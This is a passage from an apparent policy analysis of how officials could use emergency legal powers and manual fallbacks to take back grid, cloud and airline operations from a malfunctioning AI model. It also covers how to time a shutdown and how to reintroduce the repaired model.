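| Order | Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, plants must generate at the levels that dispatchers set by telephone | A rated order under the Defense Production Act for 15,000 processors to run emergency services | A rated order under the same act for 12 flights a day carrying medicine |
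| Trigger | The Energy Secretary determines that there is an emergency in the electricity supply | A designated official has determined in writing that the emergency program is necessary or appropriate to the national defense | The same kind of determination, for the medical program |
| Recipient | The grid operator and the plants' owners | The company that runs the processors | The airline, which employs the pilots |
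| Issued | Hour 4 | Hour 6 | Hour 6 |
| Expected to take effect | Hour 5 | Hour 18 | Hour 24 |

The orders are the same whether or not the companies have a manual fallback, but the results are very different.

| | With a tested fallback | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | **Reclaimed** at hour 5 | **Reallocated**: officials share out the shortage |
| Cloud | **Reclaimed**: 15,000 processors by hour 18 and all 100,000 by hour 52 | **Reallocated**: emergency services get processors that still lose one job in twenty |
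| Airline | **Reclaimed** at hour 12, at a third of its normal volume | **Stopped** at hour 3 |

### With a tested fallback

Dispatchers at the grid operator check the model's figures by calling a few plants and find that those plants have power to spare. At hour 1, six dispatchers start calling all 40 plants. At five minutes a call, they finish in 35 minutes.

Ten plants agree to raise their output at once. Each adds 112.5 megawatts, which cuts the shortage to 375 megawatts. At 4 kilowatts a home, that leaves about 94,000 homes without power. The other 30 plants have spare capacity too, but their owners face penalties if they depart from the electronic schedule, so they wait for a government order, which arrives at hour 4. Four of those plants are enough to end the shortage, and by hour 5 all 40 are following the dispatchers. The operator then disconnects the model from the plants.

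The dispatchers now have to keep working until Thursday evening. Staffing six desks for 72 hours takes 432 hours of work. If nobody works more than 12 hours a day, the operator needs 12 trained people. With eight, it could staff only four desks on average, and a round of calls would take 50 minutes.

The cloud provider has kept last year's scheduling program and still offers it to customers, so the agency can specify it in the rated order. The provider accepts the order at hour 12. It moves 5,000 processors to the old program every two hours, checking each batch before starting the next. The emergency services have their 15,000 by hour 18. The provider moves the other 85,000 voluntarily, because it is losing work on those as well, and finishes at hour 52.

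At the airline, staff export the crew records in the first hour and phone pilots to correct the records. By hour 12 they are assigning crews with a spreadsheet, but they can manage only 40 flights a day. The rated order takes effect at hour 24 and gives 12 of those flights to the medical program. Other customers share the remaining 28, and the airline cancels 80 flights a day. The order changes only what some of the aircraft carry, because the airline's staff have already taken back the service themselves.

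### Without a fallback

The Energy Secretary issues the same order at hour 4, and the plants are willing to obey. But the grid operator no longer has anyone who can work out how much power each line will carry if the plants raise their output. Guessing might end part of the shortage, but a bad guess might overload a line and black out the whole region. The staff leave the model connected and cut power to neighborhoods in turn, sparing hospitals.

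At hour 8, a second order under section 202(c) lets the operator call on data centers' backup generators, which frees 300 megawatts. The shortage falls to 1,200 megawatts, so about 300,000 homes are without power at any one time. Dispatchers arrive from a neighboring grid on Wednesday, but they don't know the region's lines or plants, and on Thursday evening the model is still setting output levels.

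The cloud provider can fill the rated order by moving other customers off 15,000 processors, but the model still assigns the work because the provider deleted its old scheduling program to save money.

The airline has no crew records outside the model, so it cannot show that any pilot has had the legally required rest. It grounds its fleet at hour 3. When the rated order arrives at hour 6, the airline cannot offer a delivery date that it expects to meet. The agency places the order with another airline, which moves the medicine a day late, but the first airline's fleet stays grounded.

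### Four orders that would have gone wrong

Officials could also have made the first version of the case worse by choosing the wrong power. Suppose a lawyer sees software disrupting the grid and starts drafting an order under section 215A, which does not cover an ordinary bug. If the mistake delays the correct order from hour 4 to hour 8, 94,000 homes spend four more hours without power. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet would be the wrong choice for the medicine, because it exists for military airlift. Closing the model's cable links would need at least a proclaimed threat of war. Even Australia's intervention power would not apply, because there has been no cyber incident.

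An order with a valid trigger can still go to the wrong company. The company named on a data center may be a landlord that controls the doors and electricity but cannot log in to the processors. Officials who send the landlord the rated order could lose 12 hours waiting for a reply. The right company may be hard to identify during a failure. When an automated cleanup job at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted some customers' connections for six hours in February 2026, Haranas notes, those affected might not have recognized Cloudflare as the source. Officials should ask each operator beforehand who could change the software at short notice, and get that person's telephone number.

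Equipment abroad complicates that question. Suppose the airline's copy of the model runs on servers in Singapore. If the American developer can log in to them from California, it can restore last month's version. If only a Singaporean company has access, an order to the airline does not legally oblige that company to help, and the airline may have to rely on its contract or on Singapore's government. Foreign equipment may also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work to other sites. The airline's simplest protection is to keep a daily copy of its crew records on a computer in its own office.

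Shutting the model down too early would be the most damaging mistake. Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, but officials could persuade the developer to suspend the model voluntarily for all three customers in the first hour. As in the earlier data center example, the plants might stay at their last output levels while demand kept rising. The airline would lose its crew records before staff had exported them. Waiting a few hours would let each company save its data and test its fallback on a small part of the service first.

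A delay like that is reasonable only while the model's behavior is stable. The operator should decide in advance how much further deterioration it will tolerate before cutting the model's connections, because the staff on duty will be under pressure both to keep the power on and to stop the model.

### Letting the AI back in

When the developer offers a repaired model on Friday, the grid operator's dispatchers will be tired and its managers will want to return to normal. After its 2025 outage, AWS disabled the faulty address automation worldwide until it had fixed the defect and added further safeguards. The grid operator could be similarly cautious and first run the repaired model without connecting it to the plants. Dispatchers would compare its schedule with their own for several days, including at least one cold evening, then let it control a few plants at a time. They should keep the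 telephone procedure ready throughout, and the operator should replace any spare parts used during the emergency before it sends the extra staff home.
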